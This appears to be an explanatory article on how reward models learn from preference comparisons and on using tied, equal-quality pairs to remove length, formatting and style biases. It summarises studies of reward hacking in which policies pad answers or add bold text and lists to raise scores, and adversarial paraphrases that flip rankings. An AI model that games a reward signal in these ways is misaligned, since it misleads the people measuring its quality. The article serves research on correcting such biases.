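# Equal-quality pairs as evidence about which response features a reward model should ignore

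## What is an equal-quality pair, and how does a reward model learn from comparisons?

Developers of language models collect large numbers of human comparisons, in which an annotator reads two responses to one prompt and marks the better one. A *reward model* learns from these comparisons to give any response a numerical score, which developers use to train a language model or to select among its outputs. Besides quality, a response's length, style or format often raises its score. An *equal-quality pair*, or *tie*, is two responses to one prompt that an annotator judged equally good or a researcher constructed to be equally good. Several research groups now train reward models on such pairs so that the scores stop depending on features unrelated to quality.

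Suppose a user asks how to descale a kettle. One answer says in a single sentence to fill the kettle with equal parts water and white vinegar, boil it, leave it for an hour, and rinse it twice. Another gives the same four steps as a numbered list, in fuller sentences and at twice the length. If an annotator marks the list as better, that label shows only that the differences between the answers add up to something positive. The extra length, the list format, or a clearer phrase could explain the preference, and this pair alone can't show which. If the annotator instead calls the two answers equally good, the label shows that the differences add up to zero. A scoring rule that adds points for length, with nothing to offset them, therefore gets the pair wrong, as does a rule that adds points only for lists.

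### From verdicts to scores

A pair in which one response carries the label "better" is a *strict pair*, and nearly all preference data consists of strict pairs. The usual way to turn them into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It links the probability of a verdict to the difference between two hidden scores:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

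Here $r(A)$ is the score of response A, and the function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference $r(A) - r(B)$ is the *margin*. The prediction depends only on the margin, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) points out that chess ratings work on the same principle, since the gap between two players' Elo ratings gives an estimate of who will win.

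Training adjusts the reward model so that the verdicts in the data become probable. For each strict pair the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(\text{winner}) - r(\text{loser})\big).$$

Suppose the reward model gives the list a score of 2 and the short answer a score of 1. The margin is 1, and the predicted probability that the list wins is 0.73. The loss is 0.31 if the annotator preferred the list and 1.31 if the annotator preferred the short answer. Widening the margin to 3 would cut the first loss to 0.05 but raise the second to 3.05, so greater confidence increases the loss on a wrong prediction by much more than it reduces the loss on a correct one.

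The loss on a strict pair never reaches zero. Widening the margin always lowers it, but at a rate that shrinks as the margin grows. This rate equals the probability that the model still gives to the losing response, which is 0.27 at a margin of 1 and 0.05 at a margin of 3. The calculation doesn't include quality, so if longer responses win often enough in the training data, a score that rises with length lowers the loss, whatever the reason they won.

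### What developers do with the score

The best-known use is *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the version that turned OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgments. They first wrote example responses, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on those. Next the contractors ranked between four and nine model outputs per prompt. A ranking of nine outputs contains up to 36 pairs, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from all the pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss. In the last step a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the language model, which in this setting goes by the name of *policy*, so that its outputs scored higher. The objective is

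$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response and $\pi$ the policy. The second term is a penalty that grows as the policy's outputs drift away from those of the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty is there because the reward model is accurate only on responses like the ones it saw in training.

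*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: for any given reward, one can write down the policy that maximizes the objective above. They then turn the formula round, so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x, y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big] + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

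Both responses of a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term drops out of the margin. The remaining terms go into the Bradley-Terry loss, which trains the language model directly. The model's own probabilities serve as an *implicit reward*, and a response scores high if training has made it more likely than it was at the start. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) uses $\beta = 0.1$. At that value, doubling the probability of the list and halving that of the short answer yields a margin of 0.14. A margin of 1 would require the ratio between the two probabilities to grow about 22,000-fold. Modest changes at each word fragment can produce that growth, because the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its fragments.

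An explicit reward model and the implicit one in DPO both fit a score to the same verdicts with the same loss, so a pattern in the verdicts that misleads the first can also mislead the second. Much of the theory about ties concerns DPO for that reason, and because its loss is easy to analyse.

Errors in the score become serious once a policy is optimized against that score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) defines *reward hacking* as what occurs when optimization shifts a model toward outputs that maximize the measured reward while the true objective gets worse. It is a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. According to Wang and colleagues, the most common form is the amplification of surface traits such as verbosity and formatting. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active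 Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) identifies the usual cause as reward models that rely on features correlated with reward instead of on real quality.

A reward model's bonus for length may do little harm while the model only ranks existing responses, because a better response will usually still outscore a slightly longer one. The bonus can lead to reward hacking once a policy is trained against the model, because the policy can always add words, which is much easier than improving the content.

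### Core features, spurious features and invariance

A *core feature* is a property of a response that makes it better or worse, such as whether the descaling method works. A *spurious feature* predicts the label in the training data without making the response better. *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) calls core features "causal"; the word "core" comes from a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026). Both papers describe a response with two lists of numbers, $\phi_c$ for the core features and $\phi_s$ for the spurious ones, and study the difference between winner and loser on each list.

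A score has *invariance* to a feature if it stays the same when only that feature changes. The two kettle answers give the same steps but differ in length and layout, so a reward model invariant to those features would give both the same score. Moya and colleagues also assume that human preferences do not change when someone alters the spurious features and leaves the core features alone. This is in some tension with one of their own examples of where spurious features come from, annotators who prefer longer or more formal responses of the same content quality, since such annotators do change their verdicts with length. The tension goes away if "spurious" is treated as a decision about what the model ought to respond to. The paper explains the term similarly, saying that spurious features may well influence annotators but by design should not determine what the model does after training.

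Whether a feature is core is not always obvious. OpenAI told the contractors who judged InstructGPT's final outputs that being helpful includes avoiding "overly long or rambling answers" (instructions reproduced in Ouyang et al.). Under those instructions, a padded version of the kettle answer is worse than the short one, so length (or at least padding) is a core feature. Someone who labels two answers of different length as equal has therefore already assumed that the difference in length doesn't affect quality.

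### A half-space and a plane

Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, $r = w \cdot \phi$. The margin on a pair is then $w \cdot \Delta\phi$, where $\Delta\phi$ is the difference between the two responses' features. The score agrees with a strict label whenever the margin is positive, so the weights can lie anywhere on one side of a plane through the origin, which is half of the space. A tie requires the margin to be exactly zero, so the weights must lie on the plane itself.

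Suppose a reward model scores responses by accuracy and length, with weights $w_a$ and $w_l$. If the winner of a strict pair is one unit more accurate and one unit longer than the loser, the model ranks the pair correctly only when $w_a + w_l > 0$. The weights (1, 0), which reward only accuracy, meet this condition, but so do (0, 1), which reward only length, and (3, −2), which reward accuracy and penalize length. More pairs with the same differences would not rule out any of these weights. A tie between two responses that differ only by one unit of length requires $w_l = 0$. Combined with the strict pair, this means $w_a > 0$, so the model rewards accuracy and ignores length.

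A model that gives every response the same score satisfies every tie, so strict pairs must supply the information that accuracy is good. A tie between two identical responses is useless, since any weights satisfy it. A single tie between different responses can also be satisfied by weights that cancel out. The two kettle answers differ in both length and layout, so a model that adds a point for length and subtracts one for lists still scores them equally. Ruling this out takes another tie, such as one between two prose answers of different lengths. Each tie whose responses differ in a new direction removes one more degree of freedom from the weights.

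This geometric picture only partly fits real reward models, which are neural networks. In the construction that Rafailov and colleagues describe, the last step of a reward model is a linear layer that turns the network's internal representation into one number. The geometry holds for that layer as long as the representation stays fixed, but training changes the representation too. Each tie adds a loss that is smallest when the margin is zero. This loss pulls the weights toward the plane but doesn't force them onto it, and the strict pairs may pull them elsewhere.

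### What developers have done with ties

Ties were part of the method from early on. Christiano and colleagues showed annotators pairs of clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games. The annotators could prefer one clip, call the two equally good, or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers put all of a label's weight on the preferred clip, or half on each if the annotator called them equally good. They left the incomparable pairs out of the database, which makes sense because only "equally good" is a claim about the two scores. They also ran tests in which a program with access to the true game score replaced the human. In games where points are rare, both clips often earned zero and the program reported indifference. The researchers noted that such ties still carry significant information for the reward model, provided they are not too common.

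OpenAI kept the half-and-half label for WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that answered questions with the help of a web browser. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons with the options better, worse and equally good, and gave ties a "soft" label of 50%. The labelling interface for InstructGPT also encouraged contractors to mark outputs of similar quality as tied, but Ouyang and colleagues report in their training details that "Ties were dropped." Meta's annotators had four grades of preference, from "significantly better" down to "marginally better", and no grade for equality. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, both the reward model and DPO used only the top two grades, so the discarded pairs were mostly *near-ties*, in which the annotator saw a small but real difference in quality.

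One reason to discard equal-quality pairs is that the Bradley-Terry formula has no outcome for a tie. The probabilities that A wins and that B wins always add up to one, although statisticians have extended the model with a third outcome. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) call discarding common and wasteful, but their own experiments with ordinary DPO support it. They trained translation and summarization models with and without the pairs closest in quality, and all the best systems were trained without them. This evidence has two limits. The close pairs in translation kept a nominal winner, the response with the slightly higher automatic quality score, so the model trained on them as strict preferences rather than as ties. The experiment also measured only task performance and distance from the starting model, and a model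 can do well on both while still relying on response length.

The most recent option is to keep the ties and pick each winner at random. Moya and colleagues introduced this method, *tie training*, in their paper on spurious correlations. They build pairs that match on core features but differ on spurious ones, then mix these randomly labelled pairs into the strict data. The loss function stays the same, and the training code needs no special handling for ties. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) instead always labels the response in the style that the strict pairs disfavour as the winner, and weights the ties so that the average style difference over the whole dataset is zero. This requires knowing in advance which style to counteract.

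Random labels and half-and-half labels look like different treatments, but their expected loss is the same. Write $m$ for the margin on a tie. With a half-and-half label the loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(m) - \tfrac{1}{2}\log\sigma(-m).$$

With a random label, the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$ half of the time and $-\log\sigma(-m)$ the other half, so its average equals the loss from the half-and-half label. At the margin of 1 from the kettle example, the random label gives a loss of either 0.31 or 1.31, and the half-and-half label always gives 0.81. If the pair is dropped, it adds no loss at any margin, so the reward model can keep scoring the list higher without penalty.

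Random labels add some noise. If 100 ties each contain a longer and a shorter response, the longer one's share of wins will typically differ from 50% by about five percentage points, and the model can learn a slight preference for longer or shorter responses from this chance imbalance. With 10,000 ties, the typical difference is half a percentage point. A developer can avoid the imbalance entirely by entering every tie twice, once with each response labeled the winner.

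## How strongly do reward models favour length, style and format?

Training on ties is worthwhile only if reward models trained on strict pairs rely on features such as length more than they should. A reward model may score longer answers higher because annotators like length for its own sake, because longer answers tend to be better (they have room for more steps and explanations), or because the model gives length more weight than those two reasons explain. Papers often call all three "length bias", but comparing the model's choices with human ones reveals only the third, where the model favours length more than people do.

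### How much of the reward came from longer outputs

Singhal, Xu and colleagues made an early measurement in *A Long Way to Go* (2023). They used PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. The first was OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons. The second held 100,000 pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange, with preferences inferred from upvotes rather than annotators. The third, RLCD, held 40,000 synthetic dialogue pairs in which the losing response came from a model prompted to be unhelpful.

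Outputs grew longer on all three datasets. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from length, the team grouped outputs from before and after training by length, in bins 20 tokens (word fragments) wide, and compared the average reward within each bin. Reward rises within the bins if training improves answers of a given length, but if training only makes answers longer, outputs move into bins that already had higher scores.

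| | WebGPT | Stack Exchange | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length before and after training (tokens) | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Pairs in the data where the longer response wins | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

The 2% estimate for WebGPT is unreliable because the outputs before and after training barely overlapped in length, leaving few bins to compare. With a stronger penalty on drifting from the starting model, the figure was 15%. The Stack Exchange outputs were already close to the length limit, so the policy had less to gain by adding words.

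The team then replaced the learned reward model with a formula that counted only tokens and gave the highest reward at a chosen target length. Language models simulating annotators compared the trained policies' outputs with the starting model's. Policies trained on the length formula won 56% of comparisons on WebGPT, 59% on Stack Exchange and 64% on RLCD. Policies trained on the learned reward models won 58%, 58% and 63%.

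The simulated annotators' own possible preference for length, which Singhal and colleagues acknowledge, can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight outputs from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, although those outputs were longer than the ones from the policy trained on the formula. Training on the formula must therefore have changed something besides length. The researchers suspect the KL penalty, which discourages repetitive padding and so may push the policy towards more descriptive text. The experiment shows that the learned reward models added little to what a token counter could achieve, but it doesn't show that the judges cared only about length.

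The last two rows of the table are on different scales and can't be compared directly. Longer responses won only 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons, yet the correlation between reward and length, measured among eight responses to the same prompt, was 0.72. That correlation means length accounts for about half of the variance in the scores, and even a small bonus for length can do that if the model has learned little else. The WebGPT reward model had learned little, picking the labelled winner in 61.5% of test pairs. On most training pairs its margin stayed near zero, and where the margin was large, whether or not the model was right, it had usually scored the longer response higher.

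The imbalance in the data explains part of this. When the team removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often, the correlation fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack Exchange, but stayed at 0.62 on RLCD. Accuracy dropped on all three datasets, reaching 52.6% on WebGPT, barely better than guessing.

These models are old and small, but *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites work reporting length correlations from the first uses of RLHF on language models up to 2026. Reward models no longer all favour longer answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) reports that several newer ones penalize verbose correct answers.

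### Pairs that differ in one feature

A correlation can't separate length from the extra content that usually comes with it. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore built pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature. They studied length, structure (list formatting), jargon, sycophancy (agreeing with and flattering the user) and vagueness (making many broad claims instead of a few specific ones).

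GPT-4o wrote a response to each query, rewrote it to exaggerate the feature, and then rewrote the exaggerated version to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites, so any side effects of rewriting would be present in both. They made 100 pairs per feature and collected three human judgments on each pair. Paid annotators judged the pairs for four of the features. Three of the researchers judged the vagueness pairs because these required specialist knowledge of language research.

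The team tested four reward models, all trained on the same open collection of preference data, Skywork, and three commercial language models acting as judges. Overall, the models favoured the exaggerated version in more than 60% of pairs and disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. The individual features differ so much that these averages say little about any one of them:

- **Length.** The reward models scored the longer version higher in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in 33.7%.
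- **Jargon.** The reward models favoured it in 47.5% of pairs and people in 20.9%.
- **Structure.** The models favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, and people chose lists about as often as the reward models did.
- **Sycophancy.** The reward models favoured the flattering version about as often as people did. The commercial judges picked it in roughly 75–85% of pairs, against about 50% for people.
- **Vagueness.** The reward models favoured the vague version in about 61% of pairs and disagreed with people in more than half.

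The models favoured length and jargon more than the annotators did, but their preference for lists was about the same. A developer may still want a reward model to ignore list formatting, but that would mean overruling the annotators, and no comparison with human choices would reveal an error.

The disagreement rates should be compared with what independent choices would produce. If a reward model and a group of people chose the jargon version at the rates above but independently of each other, they would disagree on about 49% of pairs. The measured rate was above 50%, so the reward models' choices on these pairs carried almost no information about the human ones. For lists, independent choices would produce only about 19% disagreement, because models and people both nearly always choose the list. This is also the main reason the measured rate of around 15% looks good.

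Bharadwaj and colleagues also measured how the difference in a feature between two responses correlated with which response was preferred. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for human labels and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The model favoured the exaggerated features, which people slightly disliked.

A reward model can learn to favour jargon even if no annotator likes it. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from the Skywork training data, when only one response contained jargon, that response won 54.4% of the time. In the controlled pairs, people chose it only 20.9% of the time. Technical terms in ordinary answers are probably a mild sign of quality because they tend to come with expertise and detail. When GPT-4o adds only the terms, the expertise and detail don't come with them and readers find the answer worse, but the reward model still scores it higher. The researchers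 suggest another possible reason for the gap, which is that annotators notice a feature more when it is isolated. Both explanations could be true. The imbalance in the training data was larger for lists. When only one response used a list, it won 65.5% of the time.

The method is biased towards finding faults. GPT-4o was told to make a response longer and change nothing else, which amounts to padding it. The human figure of 33.7% therefore measures dislike of padding, and people may well prefer a longer answer that says more. With 100 pairs per feature, each percentage also has a margin of error of up to about ten points, although the gaps for length and jargon are much larger than that.

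Annotators in this study could also answer "Tie". The agreement statistics exclude the 11 of 100 length pairs and the 15 sycophancy pairs that ended in a tie or a three-way split. Those pairs would have been useful for detecting a length bonus.

### Training against the exaggerated features

The same paper tests a remedy, *counterfactual data augmentation*. The researchers took training pairs in which neither response showed the feature, had GPT-4o add the feature to the losing response, and kept the original winner. They then fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases adding a few hundred ordinary pairs.

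Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between how often the models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. Most of the improvement in agreement came from vagueness, where disagreement fell by about 23 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17. For length, disagreement fell by only 3.4 points (95% confidence interval for the change, −17.8 to +11.0), so agreement may not have improved, even though the models chose the longer version 15 points less often. A model can therefore get closer to people's overall rate of choosing longer answers while still disagreeing with them about which long answers are good.

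Disagreement rose slightly for structure, from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy, from 40.6% to 44.4%. Both changes could be due to chance, but they are consistent with how the new pairs train the model. Each is a strict preference against the response with the feature, so training keeps lowering the feature's weight even after it becomes negative. The models already chose lists as often as people did, so lowering the weight further could only make them choose lists less often than people do. A tie between the same two styles would not push the weight below zero.

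### Lists, bold text and emojis

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured a wider set of formats, first counting how often each appeared in winning and losing responses. In about 50,000 votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing language models, 38.8% of winners and 31.7% of losers contained a list, and 7.6% of winners and 4.5% of losers contained bold text. When GPT-4 judged responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the gap for bold text was much larger, with 42.8% of winners and 16.8% of losers containing it. These counts don't show that anyone likes bold text for its own sake, because the models that write better answers may also format them more.

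To isolate the effect of each format, the team took responses that used it and made copies with only the format removed. This produced 200 pairs per format, constructed to be equal in quality, so an unbiased model should favour the formatted version about half of the time. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the formatted version in at least 75% of cases for all six formats tested: bold, lists, emojis, exclamation marks, links and an affirmative opening such as "Sure". For bold text, it picked the formatted version in 80% of pairs and the plain one in 1%, and called the rest ties.

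Reward models varied more. ArmoRM scored the bold version higher in 98% of pairs but was neutral on lists, at 50.5%. FsfairX favoured bold in 95.5% of pairs and lists in 68.5%, but it penalized emojis, favouring them in only 15%. OffsetBias, which its developers made by retraining FsfairX to remove other biases, favoured lists in 84% of pairs, up from 68.5%.

Such win rates show how consistently a format raises the score, but not by how much. A bonus of 0.01 on every pair would also produce a win rate of 100%. Two worked examples in the paper suggest the effect can be large enough to matter. In one, GPT-4 compared two correct calculations of the length of a building's shadow and ranked the slightly more rigorous one first, but it reversed the ranking after the researchers added bold text to the other.

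Very little data is enough to make a reward model favour a format. Zhang and colleagues started from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset labelled by GPT-4, and removed all responses containing lists or bold text. A reward model trained on the rest favoured lists in 51% of test pairs and bold in 57.5%. They then added pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted response labelled as the winner. When list pairs made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the model favoured lists in 77.5% of test pairs. At 0.14%, it favoured them in 71.5%. When bold pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the model favoured bold in 88% of test pairs.

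The set-up made this easier than it would be in practice. After the filtering, only the added pairs contained the format, so no other labels contradicted them. The format was also the only difference within each added pair, so the label's whole effect applied to the format instead of being spread over many differences, as in an ordinary pair. This should also help a developer who uses such pairs to teach a reward model to ignore the format, by choosing each winner at random.

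### What policies do with a format bonus

The team then trained policies using a reward model biased towards both bold and lists. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, rarely used bold. In offline DPO, it generated responses to all 60,000 prompts, the reward model labelled them, and the policy was trained on them in a single round. Iterative DPO used the same prompts over three rounds, each with fresh responses from the latest policy. PPO also trains on fresh responses.

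| Policy | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

When training uses fresh responses, a policy that starts using bold is rewarded for it, uses it more, and is rewarded again. Offline DPO can learn to use bold only from the few bold responses the starting model wrote. Selection alone also raised the share of responses with bold text, from 42.8% to 51.9%, when a similar reward model chose the best of 256 responses from a version of Llama 3 that was more prone to formatting.

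A developer could easily have missed the problem, because the policy's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 10.2% to 33.1% during iterative DPO. The judge, GPT-4, itself favours bold text and lists, though some of the rise may reflect better answers. Mathematics and coding scores, which don't depend on a judge's preferences, changed by only a few points.

### Wording, and which model wrote the answer

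Reward models also react to small choices of wording, which are harder to test for than length and format because nobody would list them in advance. In *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026), researchers at ETH Zürich searched for paraphrases that would reverse a reward model's ranking of pairs it had ranked correctly. At each step, they identified the five tokens in each response that most influenced the score, then told GPT-4o to reword the text at those positions without changing the meaning. They repeated this until the ranking flipped, up to a maximum of 15 times.

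On Anthropic's harmlessness test set, the procedure reversed 41.0% of the correct rankings made by one second-generation Skywork model and 37.8% of those made by another. Both were among the strongest open reward models on general tests. On TruthfulQA, where the task is to tell true answers from false ones, the procedure reversed 63.1% and 64.1%.

These rates come from a search for the worst case, and random paraphrases would flip far fewer rankings. The two models had ranked only 62–64% of the original Anthropic pairs correctly, so many of their margins were probably small. The edits were also not always neutral. In one published example, careful advice to a person who drinks to relax became a breezier reply beginning "Wow, it seems like alcohol is your go-to", which a reader might reasonably like less. The worst case still matters because training also pushes a policy towards whatever raises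 the score.

A reward model can also learn patterns that come from how its dataset was created. In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same data, so that each pair was in the training set 20 times and absent five times. If the model ranks a pair correctly only when that pair was in its training set, it has memorized the pair instead of learning a rule that covers it. They did this for two human preference datasets, then looked for features of the pairs that predicted memorization.

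The model applied a preference for length too widely. On pairs it hadn't trained on, it tended to score the longer and more complex response higher, and it had to memorize the cases in which the shorter one won. After the strength of the user's preference, the strongest predictors of memorization were details of how the dataset was made. In one collection, the predictor was which of 21 language models had written each response. In the other, it was whether the user had joined in a second wave of recruitment aimed at people with less education. These associations come from a statistical model of the reward model's behaviour, so they don't prove that the reward model computes which language model wrote a response. That is plausible, though, because Fein and colleagues also found that reward models favour or penalize the styles of particular language models.

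Human taste, quality and the reward model's excess all favour responses from the same models. Users preferred some of the 21 models, presumably in large part because those models gave better answers, and the reward model ranked the 21 in broadly the same order. A bonus for the style of a good model therefore helps on average, but it fails when a usually weaker model gives the better answer. Verhoeven and colleagues found that accuracy on unseen pairs dropped substantially in those cases.

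## Why can the reliance persist however much preference data is collected?

A reward model trained on a few thousand pairs may favour long answers because they happened to win more often in that sample. More data corrects this kind of error. In their paper on spurious correlations, Moya and colleagues argue that reward models also acquire a reliance that more data doesn't correct, because it comes from averages over the whole source of the pairs. They prove this for a simplified model in which the score is a weighted sum of features. Their theorem has an exception, which includes the ordinary-sounding case of annotators who judge only quality.

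### Where the weights come to rest

Let $\Delta\phi$ be the winner's features minus the loser's, and let $\theta$ be the change in the weights since training began. The margin is then $m = \beta\,\theta \cdot \Delta\phi$. In DPO, $\beta$ sets the strength of the KL penalty. An ordinary reward model corresponds to $\beta = 1$ with all weights starting at zero, so the results apply to both.

Each strict pair pushes the weights in the direction of $\Delta\phi$, with a strength of $\beta(1 - \sigma(m))$. The factor $1 - \sigma(m)$, the loser's predicted chance, equals ½ at a margin of zero, and for small margins it is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac{m}{4}$. Moya and colleagues assume that margins stay small enough to use this straight line in place of the curve. The line is off by less than 0.02 for margins up to 1, and by less than 0.12 for margins up to 2. The average push over all pairs is then

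$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu - \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta.$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of $\Delta\phi$, so it records how much more of each feature the winners have. The matrix $\Sigma$ is the second moment of $\Delta\phi$. Its entry $\Sigma_{cc}$ is the average squared difference in a core feature, $\Sigma_{ss}$ is the same for a spurious feature, and $\Sigma_{sc}$ is the average product of the two differences. The term with $\mu$ stays constant during training, while the term with $\Sigma$ grows with the weights and pushes against them. The weights come to rest where the two balance:

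$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu.$$

The number of pairs doesn't appear in this equation. A larger dataset gives better estimates of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, which brings the weights closer to the solution but doesn't change the solution. Changing $\beta$ doesn't help either, because it scales all the weights by the same factor.

Suppose a reward model scores responses by accuracy (core) and length (spurious), with $\beta = 2$ and

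$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \mu = \begin{pmatrix} 0.10 \\ 0.08 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Winners are on average 0.10 units more accurate and 0.08 units longer than losers. Solving $\theta_a + 0.5\,\theta_l = 0.10$ and $0.5\,\theta_a + \theta_l = 0.08$ gives an accuracy weight of 0.08 and a length weight of 0.04. The typical margin is about 0.2, well within the range where the straight-line approximation works. Labels are very noisy at margins this small, and if the differences are normally distributed, the more accurate response wins only about 54% of these pairs.

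### Mean bias and leakage

For one core and one spurious feature, the spurious weight is

$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta} \cdot \frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}.$$

Moya and colleagues call the part with $\mu_s$ *mean spurious bias* and the part with $\mu_c$ *correlation leakage*. In the example, mean bias contributes 0.107 to the length weight and leakage contributes −0.067, for a total of 0.04. Leakage lowers the length weight when the two features rise together, although its name suggests that weight spills over from accuracy to length. Winners are 0.10 units more accurate, and each unit of accuracy comes with half a unit of length, so their accuracy alone would make them 0.05 units longer. They are 0.08 units longer, and only the unexplained 0.03 gives length a weight of its own.

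Either channel alone can give length a nonzero weight. If accuracy and length were uncorrelated, so that $\Sigma_{sc} = 0$, mean bias would still give length a weight of 0.08. If winners and losers had the same average length, but accuracy and length were still correlated, the weights would be 0.133 for accuracy and −0.067 for length. The model would then penalize length. More accurate answers tend to be longer, so the winners would have been longer on average unless length had counted against them.

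The equation also shows that the correlation between score and length is a poor guide to the length weight. Its second row is $\Sigma_{sc}\theta_c + \Sigma_{ss}\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\mu_s$, and the left side measures how strongly score and length vary together across pairs. When $\mu_s = 0$, they don't vary together, even though the length weight is −0.067. Singhal and colleagues came close to this case when they balanced their data by length. The near-zero correlations they then measured on two datasets are about what the equation predicts, but such correlations don't mean that those reward models had stopped using length.

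### How much of the error more data removes

A length weight does no harm as long as length keeps its usual relation to quality. Trouble starts when the pairs at deployment differ from those in training. Let $J_Q(\theta)$ be the average of $\log\sigma(m)$ over deployment pairs, so that higher is better. Write $\hat\theta$ for the weights learned from $n$ training pairs, $\theta_{\text{train}}$ for the weights that unlimited data from the same source would give, and $\theta_Q$ for the best weights at deployment. The shortfall at deployment splits into two parts:

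$$J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\hat\theta) = \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_Q) - J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}})}_{\text{shift error}} + \underbrace{J_Q(\theta_{\text{train}}) - J_Q(\hat\theta)}_{\text{estimation error}}.$$

The estimation error disappears as $\hat\theta$ approaches $\theta_{\text{train}}$. The shift error doesn't contain $\hat\theta$, so the amount of data can't affect it. In the example, the estimated length weight varies by chance around 0.04, typically by about 0.016 with 5,000 pairs and about 0.0016 with 500,000.

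Moya and colleagues also bound the estimation error, with high probability, by a multiple of

$$\Gamma_n = B\sqrt{\lambda} + \beta\,\sqrt{8\,\big[\,d + \ln(1/\delta)\,\big]\,/\,n},$$

where $d$ is the number of features, $\delta$ the probability that the bound fails, $B$ a cap on the size of the weights, and $\lambda$ the strength of a penalty on large weights. With the settings of their linear experiment ($d = 10$, $\delta = 0.05$, $B = 1$, $\lambda = 0.0001$ and $\beta = 1$), $\Gamma_n$ falls from 0.73 at 200 pairs to 0.056 at 50,000. The multiplier grows with the difference between training and deployment. The bound also requires that deployment pairs don't differ mainly in ways that the training pairs hardly covered.

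If the core averages stay the same, moving from training to deployment changes the objective by about

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\,\theta_s\,\big(\mu_s^{Q} - \mu_s^{P}\big),$$

where $P$ stands for training and $Q$ for deployment. Suppose winners at deployment are 0.08 units shorter than losers instead of 0.08 units longer. The average margin in the example then drops from 0.022 to 0.010, so more than half of the model's average lead for the better response is gone. Moya and colleagues give the example of code. Correct solutions in the training data may be verbose because experts wrote them, while at deployment the verbose code comes from beginners and is wrong. Even if the correlation only vanishes, length still adds noise to the ranking, and the model underrates concise correct solutions.

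In a summary for lay readers, Moya and colleagues conclude that more training data doesn't fix the problem unless the structure of the supervision also changes. The split into two errors doesn't establish this by itself. The shift error doesn't depend on the amount of data, but it may be zero if training leaves no weight on the spurious feature.

### When the two channels cancel

The theorem is that if $\mu_s$ or $\Sigma_{sc}$ is nonzero, then the spurious weight is "generically" nonzero, which a footnote defines as nonzero outside a set of problems of measure zero. The exception, given in the proof, is when mean bias and leakage cancel exactly. With one core and one spurious feature, this happens only if $\mu_s/\mu_c = \Sigma_{sc}/\Sigma_{cc}$. In the example, that is the line $\mu_s = 0.5\,\mu_c$, and two averages picked at random would almost never fall on it.

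However, annotators don't pick averages at random. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows that one standard kind of annotator always produces data on the line.

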